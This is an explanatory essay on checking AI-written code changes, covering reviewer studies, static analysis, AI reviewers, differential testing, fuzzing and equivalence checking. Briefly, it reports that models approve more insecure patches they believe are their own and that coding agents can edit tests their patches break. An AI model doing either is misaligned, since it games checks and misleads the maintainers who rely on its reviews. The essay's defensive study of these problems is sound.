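The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

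Asking for a security review raised the share of reviewers who found a vulnerability from 12% to 54%, averaged over both flaws, or about four and a half times. The paper describes reviewers as eight times more likely to find one, but that figure is an odds ratio. Neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the change.

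The reviewers' own explanations fit these results. Those without security instructions often said they had concentrated on other things, such as structure and readability. Some lacked the security knowledge, and one assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment. About four in ten of those with instructions still missed the MD5 problem, perhaps because an instruction can redirect attention without helping reviewers understand why MD5 is unsafe.

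A second reviewer helps little if neither is thinking about security. If each has a 3% chance of noticing the logged password and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. If security instructions raise each reviewer's chance to 46%, the combined chance is about 71%. Both figures are probably too high, because real reviewers tend to share blind spots.

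The experiment has limits. Of the 522 people who opened it, 357 dropped out, and those who finished were reviewing unfamiliar code for a five-dollar donation to charity. Maintainers know their own projects better, have more to lose, and are busier. Unlike maintainers doing ordinary reviews, the participants also knew they were in a study.

Braz and colleagues used code written by people, and there is less evidence on how well people detect problems in AI-generated code. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 developers worked with an AI assistant while researchers watched, and only two caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the generated code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other found further problems by asking the assistant whether there were any. These developers were directing the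 AI, as Dana was, and the person directing the AI is often the only one who looks at the code before it becomes a pull request.

### Whether an AI label changes how people read

Some kernel maintainers wanted AI labels because they read machine-written patches differently. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers read code differently when it is labelled as AI-generated. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers marked some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool and showed a prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the mark, and others saw the same passage without it.

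Participants looked at marked code for longer. The mark added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and 15 seconds (60%) to a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages.

However, the pattern of eye movements hardly changed. Researchers treat short jumps between points as a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading and long jumps as a sign of skimming, and the average jump was about the same length with and without the mark. Several participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues found only that they had spent more time on it. Participants may have spent part of that time on the mark itself, which highlighted the code and gave them a prompt to compare it with.

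Developers also disagreed about what the label implied. Twelve of the 32 changed what they looked for. Those who distrusted AI checked the logic more closely, while those who trusted it looked more at style and consistency. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from an AI than from a person and reported paying little attention to the marked code, although the eye tracker recorded more time on it. A reviewer who looks mainly at style because of a label could overlook the missing path check.

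The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so the experiment does not show whether the extra seconds helped. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that little evidence yet exists on how approval decisions differ between human and AI authors.

### The time it takes to read the code

In 2026, Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) reports that the original had about 535,000 lines.

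Reading speed varies with the code. In the eye-tracking experiment, participants had up to 10 minutes for files that averaged 77 lines, which is about 460 lines an hour if they used all the time. Those files were self-contained. A reviewer who has to follow calls into other files will be slower, so 200 to 400 lines an hour is a reasonable assumption for a large project. If the Rust version is about as long as the original, one careful reading takes:

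- 535,000 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours at the faster speed
- 535,000 ÷ 200 = 2,675 hours at the slower speed.

For one person working 40 hours a week, that is 33 to 67 weeks. To keep up with the port, 15 to 30 people would have had to read eight hours a day for all 11 days. A single engineer reading 24 hours a day at the faster speed would have covered about a fifth of the code.

The engineer must therefore have supervised mostly by means other than reading every line. A port is unusually well suited to other checks because, unlike a new feature, it has an existing program that defines what the new code should do, and developers can test one against the other.

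Reviewing ordinary pull requests also takes a lot of time. In the AIDev data, agents' pull requests outside security work changed 1,556 lines on average, which would take four to eight hours to read, though a few huge ones probably inflate that average. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. Spending even five minutes on each would have occupied about 57,000 people full time for the month.

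### The load on maintainers

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, feel this growth most directly. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published in October 2026, reports that 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those in large projects, have seen contributions grow since generative AI arrived. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work, with a higher estimate of 31% in large projects.

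*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 234 respondents. The shares it gives are respondents' impressions rather than counts. Maintainers of large projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality. About a quarter of maintainers have no check for AI-assisted code. Three in four use AI tools to help vet incoming changes, usually to summarise them or look for logic errors.

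Respondents who use AI also said it cuts their review time by more than 40%. If that is right, a maintainer can review about two-thirds more changes in the same hours, which is not enough for a project whose submissions have doubled. The saving shrinks on complex work, where careful review matters most.

Six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. This is compatible with the maintainers' complaints, because a few careless people with agents can produce a large share of the submissions.

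Maintainers can often dismiss AI slop quickly. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had explicitly flagged as slop. The number of these pull requests peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them, typically closed them within three days and usually gave no reason. The reasons they did give ranged from a failed build to a feeling that the code looked like AI. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases.

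Better submissions may not reduce the work. In 2025 the curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer tool, complained that bogus AI-written vulnerability reports were overwhelming it. By April 2026, its lead developer said that the slop had stopped and that the project was receiving a growing number of good reports, almost all prepared with AI. A maintainer can close a bad report in minutes, but a good one needs investigation and a fix. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar argument about code from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They accept that quality may improve as models do, but say that a person still has to assess the added volume.

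### Whether human review should stay mandatory

The first argument for keeping human review is that a person should be responsible for what gets merged. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals, and estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) argues that projects should judge whether a contributor understands and has tested a fix, whatever tools they used. The maintainer still decides what to merge, because the library's users trust a person to do so.

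People also know things about a project that are not in its code. Watanabe and colleagues found that changes were rejected for reasons such as a preference for another solution. These are decisions about what the project should become, and passing tests cannot settle them. A second human reviewer also makes it harder for one person to direct an agent to insert a back door, even if that reviewer is mediocre at finding bugs.

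*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and found that defects introduced by AI last longer and spread further where review is shallow. Projects with shallow review may also have fewer maintainers and weaker tests, so review may not be the only cause.

Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that requiring approval makes people review the change. Reviewers who were not thinking about security found the logged password 3% of the time, and half of agents' routine pull requests closed within 7 minutes. If a rule requires more reading than people have time for, they will approve changes without reading them. That could be worse than having no rule, because others rely on the recorded approval.

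One approach is to keep each review small enough to do properly. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, describes teams that refuse pull requests of more than 500 lines, require authors to review their own code first, or have them explain it in a live walkthrough. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, 500 lines take 1.25 to 2.5 hours to review. But an agent can easily split 5,000 lines into ten pull requests, which leaves the total reading time unchanged. Requiring authors to explain their changes is harder to get around, and it shifts some of the work back to them.

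Another reply, from De Icaza, is to have AI systems review a patch before a person reads it. In SwiftTerm, AI reviewers routinely find design flaws and side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. This helps if the maintainer then reads the patch with those findings in mind. If the maintainer reads only the AI's summary, the human approval adds little, and its value depends on the AI reviewer's accuracy.

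The critics are right about blanket rules. A project that requires the same approval for a spelling correction and a change to its login code will teach its reviewers to approve changes without reading them carefully. It should save their time for code where a mistake could cause serious harm, and tell them what to look for. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, a short instruction helped more than adding either checklist to it. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts once reviewers see the same reminder on every pull request, so the instruction should be specific to the code under review.

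The upload patch changes only four lines, so Kim has time to read it properly. But the description mentions a crash, and a reviewer who thinks only about the crash will see that the patch fixes it and could miss the deleted check. Kim would be much more likely to notice the deletion if the project attached the question "Can a visitor still write only inside the upload folder?" to every change in `save_upload`.

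## Static analysis and AI review of a patch

Few projects have enough reviewers to read every change closely, but software can examine every patch. Static analysis tools look for bugs in source code without running it. For example, a tool can detect path traversal by tracing a file name from a visitor's request to the place where the program writes the file, and raising an alert if nothing checks the name on the way. AI reviewers are language models that read a patch and comment on it. They do similar work without fixed rules.

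### Reporting only new problems

An old project can have a long list of unresolved alerts, and Facebook found that giving developers such a list did little good. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how the company first ran its analyser, Infer, on its whole Android codebase every night. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 issues to developers, who fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false alarms.

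Facebook then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues. The analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed. Developers said review comments reached them while they were still thinking about the code and usually concerned their own work. With the nightly list, they had to drop one problem to take up another, sometimes one caused by somebody who had left the company.

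A tool can report only what a patch changes by analysing the code before and after the patch and comparing the two lists of alerts. Infer sorts the alerts into introduced, fixed and pre-existing issues, and by default comments only on the introduced ones. Infer also has to finish during the review. Analysing a whole app could take over an hour, so Infer summarises what each function needs and returns, and uses the summary wherever other code calls that function. This lets it follow a bug across several files in the 15 to 20 minutes that Facebook allowed for a change.

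### Matching old and new alerts

Line numbers are a poor way to match alerts across versions of the code, because a comment inserted at the top of a file moves everything below it. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) describes a method that starts with exact matches, then looks for alerts that have moved only slightly, and finally compares the surrounding code. Even this method fails when someone renames or moves a file.

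Semgrep, another static analysis tool, gives each alert a fingerprint that does not depend on its line number. For an alert in the upload library, it might combine:

```
file path:  uploads.py
rule:       unchecked-upload-path
match:      target = UPLOADS / name ... target.write_bytes(data)
index:      0
```

The dots stand for any code in between, so an unrelated line added there does not change the fingerprint. The index distinguishes repeated matches in one file. But if Dana moves `uploads.py` to another folder, every alert in it gets a new fingerprint, so old problems can look new. Infer accepts a list of renamed files to avoid this.

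Matching can also hide a new problem. If a patch removes one unsafe write and adds an identical one elsewhere in the same file, the two alerts have the same fingerprint, so Semgrep would treat the new alert as old.

CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, takes a simpler approach on pull requests. It used to show every alert unique to the branch, even those unrelated to the patch. In March 2023, GitHub limited it to alerts inside the lines that the pull request changed (GitHub, 2023). A renamed but unedited file has no changed lines, so its old alerts do not appear.

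### When unchanged code becomes unsafe

GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI* explains that that filter uses line numbers from the new version of each file, where deleted lines no longer exist. A patch that only deletes lines therefore produces no alerts on the pull request, even if it deletes a security check.

The filter keeps an alert only if its main location or a related location falls in the changed lines. The upload patch adds one line and does not touch the dangerous operation, `target.write_bytes(data)`. If CodeQL attaches the alert to that write and lists the place where the visitor's file name enters the program as the related location, the filter discards the alert because neither location is on the added line.

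CodeQL may well have found the problem before the filter removed the finding. GitHub (2026) describes how CodeQL combines a database of the changed code with a stored database of the whole codebase. A full scan after the merge could report the missing check, but the vulnerability would already be in the official code, and the report would appear in the kind of list that Facebook's developers ignored.

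Semgrep compares alerts instead of lines, so it could report the unchanged write if a rule covers it. But its pull request scans cover only modified files and do not follow data from one file to another. If the path check were in a separate file, `paths.py`, and a patch weakened it there, Semgrep would not scan `uploads.py`, where the unsafe write happens.

GitLab's scanner partly solves this by also scanning files that depend on the modified ones, up to a set depth. GitLab's *Faster Advanced SAST* still warns that a partial scan can miss vulnerabilities, and proposes that such a scan never list an old vulnerability as resolved. For security-critical code, a project can compare full scans of both versions without the line filter, though this takes longer.

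### Semantic differencing

An ordinary diff compares lines of text, while semantic differencing compares the program's structure, data flow or behaviour, so it can ignore edits that change only the text. For example, SemanticDiff, a commercial tool, treats `foo(a=1, b=2)` and `foo(b=2, a=1)` as identical because Python matches these arguments by name.

Many such tools start from a syntax tree, in which an `if` statement is a node with its condition and body below it. *BDiff* (2025) describes GumTree as an influential algorithm for comparing two trees. For the upload patch, a tree comparison would list a deleted `if` statement whose body raised an error. A reviewer can also see this deletion in a text diff, but a program can recognise it in the tree and, for instance, request a second reviewer.

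*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) adds two kinds of context to a tree comparison: the conditions that decide whether the changed code runs, and the places its values come from and go to. In the upload library, this would show how the file name reaches the disk:

```
before:  name -> target -> inside UPLOADS? -> write_bytes
after:   name -> target --------------------> write_bytes
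```

The patch created a code path that reaches the write without a check. A tool that compares code paths between the two versions can report this even though the line containing the write is unchanged.

Researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, compare behaviour more directly. Their analysis computes a condition that describes the inputs on which two versions give different results. The condition may include some inputs on which the versions actually agree, but if it is empty, the patch is guaranteed to preserve behaviour. An ideal comparison of the upload patch would give this:

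| File name | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Crashes | Saves the file as "unnamed" |
| `photo.jpg` | Saves the file in the folder | Saves the file in the folder |
| `../settings.py` | Refuses the file | Overwrites the website's settings |

The agent's summary mentioned only the first row. With the table, Kim would not have to work out what the deleted lines did. A tool still cannot determine which differences Dana wanted. File paths are also hard to analyse because their meaning depends on the operating system and the files already on disk. Running both versions on chosen inputs is often easier, but it covers only those inputs.

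Tools can also compare the capabilities of two versions of a package. Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) lists the capabilities, such as network access, that Go packages gain between two versions. Such a comparison would not help with the upload patch, since the library could already write files. It is better suited to changes like the malicious Cline release, which began installing another program. *Preflight* (2026) compares published packages, looking for capabilities it observes in the new version but not in the old one. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) examined updates to 1,000 widely used npm packages and found that small "patch" updates mostly needed no new capabilities, so a patch update that does need them deserves a closer look.

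### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer typically gets the diff, a description of the change and access to the rest of the code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. The researchers collected 265 real vulnerabilities from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and traced nearly all of them to the change that introduced them. They confirmed most cases by checking that the same attack failed before the change, succeeded after it, and failed again after the repair.

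Eight models then reviewed the original changes without any hint of what was wrong. A model got credit only if it explained the actual cause. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the reviews, although it was also one of the models tested. A second AI grader agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
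| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The top four are too close to rank. These rates look far better than those of the human reviewers given no security instructions in Braz and colleagues' experiment, but the code was different, so the results are not directly comparable.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One nine-line change to curl left the program using memory it had already freed. All eight models commented on the right file, but four described a memory leak instead. A maintainer who followed that advice could fix the leak and leave the vulnerability in place. The models also found about seven in ten flaws that involved one file, but fewer than four in ten that involved five or more.

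Tools designed for security review did not always help. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, at about ten times the cost.

A reviewer can also block a bad patch for the wrong reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, gave 31 vulnerable pull requests to CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer. It blocked 24 but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. It identified none of the seven vulnerabilities for which the evidence was outside the files the patch touched. CodeQL's standard security rules applied to 21 of the 31 pull requests and found none of the target vulnerabilities.

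Another part of Chen and colleagues' test closely resembles the upload patch. They reversed 37 real security fixes, so that each diff visibly removed a protection. Their own AI reviewer, PRGuard, identified the vulnerability in all 37, whether it ran on GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek v4-pro. But it blocked only 26 of the pull requests with GPT-5.5 and 33 with DeepSeek. A good AI reviewer would probably notice the deleted path check, but a project that looks only at the verdict could still merge the patch.

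Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Chen and colleagues also tested PRGuard on 50 safe pull requests. It wrongly blocked five (10%) with GPT-5.5 and four (8%) with DeepSeek. With only 50 cases, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. The safe pull requests all contained complete security fixes, so the rate for ordinary patches may be different.

Weaker models can be much noisier. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) had three small open models scan whole files and reported many false positives and very low accuracy. Conventional tools are also noisy. *SeRe* (2026) cites an earlier study in which combining several static analysers found more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant.

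### Whether models miss their own errors

A model that reviews its own patch might overlook the same problem twice. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this by asking models to review 89 pieces of code they had generated, all of which a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (78.7%), so a separate review is worthwhile even with the same model. The experiment does not show whether a different model would have caught more.

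Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-model and mixed-model review on a set of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study is small, and planted errors may differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

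According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rate a patch as more correct and less risky when it appears to be their own, and they approve more insecure patches in that case. Running the review in a new session that contains only the patch and the project should reduce this effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that some earlier measurements of self-preference confused bias with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own work because that work is better.

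Models from different companies also miss many of the same flaws. All eight models in Yang and colleagues' test missed the same 23 of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about 1 in 5,400, so there would probably have been no flaw that all eight missed. Some flaws are hard for every reviewer, which may explain much of the overlap. Adding more models soon stops helping much, since the best four together found 241 flaws and all eight found 242.

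### How many alerts are real

A tool can catch most flaws and still produce mostly false alarms, because most patches are safe. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 patch in 100 adds a flaw, and that a tool catches 80% of the flawed patches but also raises an alert on 5% of the safe ones. For 10,000 patches:

- 100 patches add a flaw, and the tool catches 80 of them.
- 9,900 patches are safe, and the tool raises an alert on 495 of them.
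- The tool raises 575 alerts, of which 80 are real.

The share of real alerts is 80 ÷ 575, or about 14%. A reviewer has to look at about seven alerts to find one real flaw. Changing one of the invented figures at a time shows which matters most:

| Change to the example | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The tool catches every flaw | 17% |
| The tool raises an alert on 1% of safe patches | 45% |
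| 10 patches in 100 add a flaw | 64% |

Even perfect detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real, while reducing false alarms raises it a great deal, so a detection rate alone is not enough to choose a tool. Semgrep offers an optional AI filter that holds back comments it classifies as likely false positives. Such a filter can raise the share of real alerts, but it can also hide a real flaw.

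The absence of an alert is also useful evidence. In the original example, 20 of the 9,425 patches with no alert contain a flaw, so the chance that such a patch is flawed is about 0.2%, down from 1% before the scan.

The last row of the table suggests where to use an expensive AI review. If flaws are more common in patches to code that handles files, passwords or permissions, a larger share of the same tool's alerts on those patches will be real.

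## Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

Differential testing runs the versions of a program before and after a patch on the same inputs and compares the results. Unlike static analysis, which works out what a patch could do, it shows what the patch does on those inputs.

### The upload patch on four file names

To test the upload patch, Kim would:

1. Choose some file names, including kinds that the patch's description does not mention.
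2. For each name, make two identical copies of a test folder, so that neither run can affect the other.
3. Run the old version of `save_upload` in one copy and the new version in the other.
4. Record every error, and every file that either version created or changed.
5. Decide which of the differences Dana wanted.

If the test folder contains `settings.py` and an empty folder called `uploads`, the results on Linux are:

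```
file name           old version                new version
(missing)           TypeError, no file         writes uploads/unnamed
photo.jpg           writes uploads/photo.jpg   writes uploads/photo.jpg
../settings.py      ValueError, no file        overwrites settings.py
trip/../photo.jpg   writes uploads/photo.jpg   FileNotFoundError, no file
```

Dana wanted only the first difference. Besides the known vulnerability, the test shows a small bug in the last row that even a careful reader of the diff could miss. The old code simplified the path before opening the file, so it didn't matter that there is no folder called `trip`. The patch removed that step too.

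Kim has to check the disk as well as the function's result. The old version raises an error for `../settings.py`, so either check would show the difference. If the old version silently ignored such names instead, both versions would return the same result, and Kim would find the problem only by seeing that the settings file had changed.

Some programs give different results on every run, for instance because they print the time. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) removes such details from the output. It also reruns each test on both versions and discards the test if either result has changed.

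### Finding inputs that reach the change

Kim might not think of trying `../settings.py` as an input. DiffTestGen has a language model write the tests. It gives the model a list of the public functions that lead to the changed code, and later a list of the changed lines the tests missed. The tests exposed a difference between the old and new versions in 78.2% of 463 pull requests to Python projects. Many of those differences were probably intended, since most pull requests are supposed to change behavior.

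DiffTestGen counts the changed lines that the tests run in both versions. This matters for the upload patch because the deleted check exists only in the old version, so tests could run every line of the new version without triggering the check.

### Fuzzing changed code

A fuzzer generates many inputs, usually by randomly changing existing ones, and checks whether any crash the program. A greybox fuzzer also tracks which parts of the program each input runs, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts as starting points for further changes.

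Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of 23,000 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. They consider it impractical to fuzz every commit thoroughly, so their fuzzer tests all the commits together and concentrates on code that changed recently or often. Directed fuzzers instead aim at chosen lines, such as those in one patch.

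Time is the main constraint. *Effectiveness and Scalability of Fuzzing Techniques in CI/CD Pipelines* (2022) contrasts the 24 hours researchers recommend for fuzzing with the 10 minutes developers consider reasonable for a build. The CI tool ClusterFuzzLite therefore fuzzes each pull request briefly and does longer runs separately, according to GitHub.

In *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*, Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) measured what short runs can find by testing six fuzzers on ten real bugs in C and C++ projects, each introduced by a known commit. To imitate a project that fuzzes regularly, they started from inputs saved during two weeks of fuzzing the version before the bug. At least one fuzzer found five of the bugs within five minutes. A sixth was found within an hour, but no fuzzer found it in more than a quarter of its attempts. No fuzzer found the other four.

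The saved inputs made a large difference. For a bug in haproxy, a program that distributes network traffic, the fuzzer AFL succeeded within five minutes in 95% of attempts with the saved inputs and in none with the project's own test files. Fuzzers aimed at the changed lines did not clearly beat general ones. Some of the targeted fuzzers spent much of their time preparing the program, and one, SelectFuzz, took about ten times as long as AFL to prepare it.

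Language models can supply better starting inputs. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, gave a model the message and diff of 72 commits and asked for inputs that would trigger a bug. Their tool took under two minutes per commit on average and found as many bugs as the directed fuzzer WAFLGo found in 24 hours. Giving the model's inputs to a fuzzer doubled that number. Adding an average of 17 words to uninformative commit messages significantly increased the number of bugs found. The upload patch's message mentions only missing names, so it could steer a model away from trying unusual paths.

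An ordinary fuzzer would not report the upload vulnerability even if it tried `../settings.py`, because the new version overwrites the file without crashing. The fuzzer needs either a rule to check, such as "no file outside the folder may change", or the old version to compare with.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) uses such a comparison to look for back doors during ten-minute fuzzing runs. Its tool, Lily, records the kinds of request a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alert when the new version makes an unusual combination of requests that the old version does not make on the same input. Across 13 backdoored commits, Lily caught the back door 90% of the time on average, and it wrongly flagged 0.2% of 432 safe commits. It would probably miss the upload patch, because it records that the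 program wrote a file but not which file, and every normal upload writes one.

### How much a clean run is worth

Suppose that a fault appears on one random input in a million. If *p* is the chance that one input reveals it, the chance that *n* independent inputs all miss it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

With *p* at one in a million, a million tries give e⁻¹, or about 37%.

| Tries | Chance of missing the fault |
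|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% |
| 2 million | 14% |
| 3 million | 5% |
| 5 million | 0.7% |

By the same formula, a tester who sees no failure in *n* random tries can be 95% confident only that the fault appears on fewer than about 3 in *n* such inputs. Real users and attackers do not choose their inputs at random, so the fault may be far more common in practice.

Suppose a tester tries the upload patch on names made of random characters, each with 256 possible values. About one name in 17 million starts with `../`, so a million tries would include no such name 94% of the time. A name that starts with `/`, such as `/tmp/x`, also escapes the folder, because Python discards the folder when a program joins the two. One random name in 256 starts with a slash, so a thousand tries would miss all such names only about 2% of the time.

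Someone hiding a back door can make random inputs much less likely to trigger it. In 2011, attackers altered the file server vsFTPd so that logging in with the user name `:)` gave them control of the machine. A random pair of characters matches that about once in 65,536 tries. For a secret of eight random characters, the odds are one in 2⁶⁴, and finding it at a million tries a second would take about 585,000 years on average. A greybox fuzzer can do better if the program checks the secret one character at a time, because each correct character makes the program run new code.

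### Proving that two versions agree

Equivalence checking tries to prove that two versions agree on every possible input. Full agreement is the wrong goal for a bug fix, since the new version would have to keep the bug. Regression verification usually asks for less. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, use a condition that, for ordinary functions, amounts to this:

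For every input *x*, if *f*₁(*x*) satisfies φ, then *f*₂(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*).

Here *f*₁ is the old version, *f*₂ is the new version, and φ is a property that identifies the behaviour worth keeping. The new version may differ from the old one wherever the old one violated φ.

A poor choice of φ can make the check miss the upload vulnerability. If φ is "the function finishes without an error", the old version violates it on a missing name, which is the crash Dana wanted to fix, and on `../settings.py`, which it refuses by raising an error. The check would then allow the new version to do anything on either input. If φ instead counts the refusal as correct behaviour, the check reports `../settings.py` as a counterexample.

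No procedure can decide equivalence for all programs, and practical tools still often fail on small ones. Charalambous and colleagues ran their tool on 272 pairs of C programs written to test equivalence checkers. With a limit of five minutes per query, it determined whether the programs were equivalent for 70 pairs.

They then had language models write contracts, short statements of what a function requires and guarantees. The checker can use a contract in place of the function's code, which makes the proof smaller. It first proves that the old version satisfies the contract, so a wrong contract cannot lead to a false proof. Contracts raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the model, but most of the new ones were false alarms. With Claude Opus 4.8, only 9 of the 35 additional verdicts were correct. The tool wrongly declared at most one pair equivalent, and whether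 that verdict was wrong depends on the definition of equivalence.

The models also produced usable contracts for 36 to 40 of 51 programs that averaged about 20 lines, and for up to five of six functions in a 1,000-line program that reads security certificates. Its developers had spent five months verifying that program by hand. These results suggest a project could try the method on one critical C function, such as a path check, before relying on it for a whole application.

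AI has mainly reduced the work of writing proofs. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) cites an earlier project that needed 8.9 lines of proof for each line of code. At that ratio, Bun's 535,000 lines would need about 4.8 million lines of proof. A model can draft the proof and a checker can reject its mistakes, but passing the checker does not show that φ describes what the users need.

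### Saying which change is wanted

A security fix has to change what the program does, so a difference between versions doesn't by itself mean the patch is bad. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) separates the inputs that trigger the vulnerability from those the old version handled without crashing. A patch should change the program's behavior only on the first group.

One example comes from OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, where an attacker could use certain names to make the program write outside its allotted memory. A faulty patch blocked the attack by rejecting every valid name, yet it compiled and passed the project's tests. Running the old and patched versions on a harmless name immediately exposed the problem, because only the old version created a file.

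Sarker and Lahiri tested this method on 251 faulty patches, made by altering real fixes, and 134 correct ones. Running the patched programs and looking only for new failures identified 6% of the faulty patches. Comparing the patched programs with the old versions identified 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Weaknesses in the comparison caused only 29% of these false alarms. In other cases, the developers had deliberately done more than fix the crash, for instance by also handling an error that the old code ignored.

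The pull request's description can help separate intended differences from unintended ones. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, uses a language model to compare each difference with the stated purpose of the change. In one case, a pull request meant to add support for new kinds of array to the scientific library SciPy also changed a calculated value from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The tool found 19 regressions in four Python projects, and developers confirmed 10 of the 13 that Pradel reported to them. But only 58% of the differences it classified as unintended really were, and it missed 40% of the unintended ones. A dishonest author could also describe a harmful change as a feature.

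People also find these judgements hard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Differential tests against the human-written fixes flagged 260 of them. The auditors examined 77 of those and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with the test input.

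Dana could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down the intended change before the agent starts:

```
missing or empty name:   save the file as "unnamed"
any other name:          do what the old version did
```

Kim can review these two lines quickly, and a tool can test the patch against them. Both `../settings.py` and `trip/../photo.jpg` would count as failures. The second line would also preserve any vulnerability already in the old version, so a patch meant to add a missing path check would need a different rule.

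### Tests from the agent that wrote the patch

Coding agents often submit tests with their patches. For the upload library, the agent might add this one:

```python
def test_missing_name():
    save_upload(None, b"data")
    assert (UPLOADS / "unnamed").read_bytes() == b"data"
```

Because the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one, it is good evidence that the patch fixes the crash. But an agent that did not consider the purpose of the deleted check is unlikely to write a test for that purpose. The agent can also edit an existing test that its patch breaks. A project should therefore also run the tests as they were before the patch, and have a person approve any change to them.

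Differential testing makes an agent's tests more useful because the old version supplies the expected result. The agent only has to choose the inputs. Another agent that has not seen the first one's reasoning can add more inputs.

### How repair systems validate their patches

According to *PatchIsland* (2026), automated repair systems, which find and fix vulnerabilities with little human help, typically compile the patched program, confirm that the original attack no longer works, and run the project's tests. Researchers call a patch that passes these checks "plausible", because it may only suppress the symptom. The upload patch runs, stops the crash and passes the tests, so it is plausible.

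*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a step. After the attack succeeds on the original program and fails on the patched one, the system removes the patch, and the attack must succeed again. This rules out an unrelated cause for the failure. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but the results came from the agent's own transcript, and the researchers did not rerun the attacks. Even a genuine pass shows only that the patch stops that attack. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a patch can pass every such check and still leave the flaw open to attack by another route.

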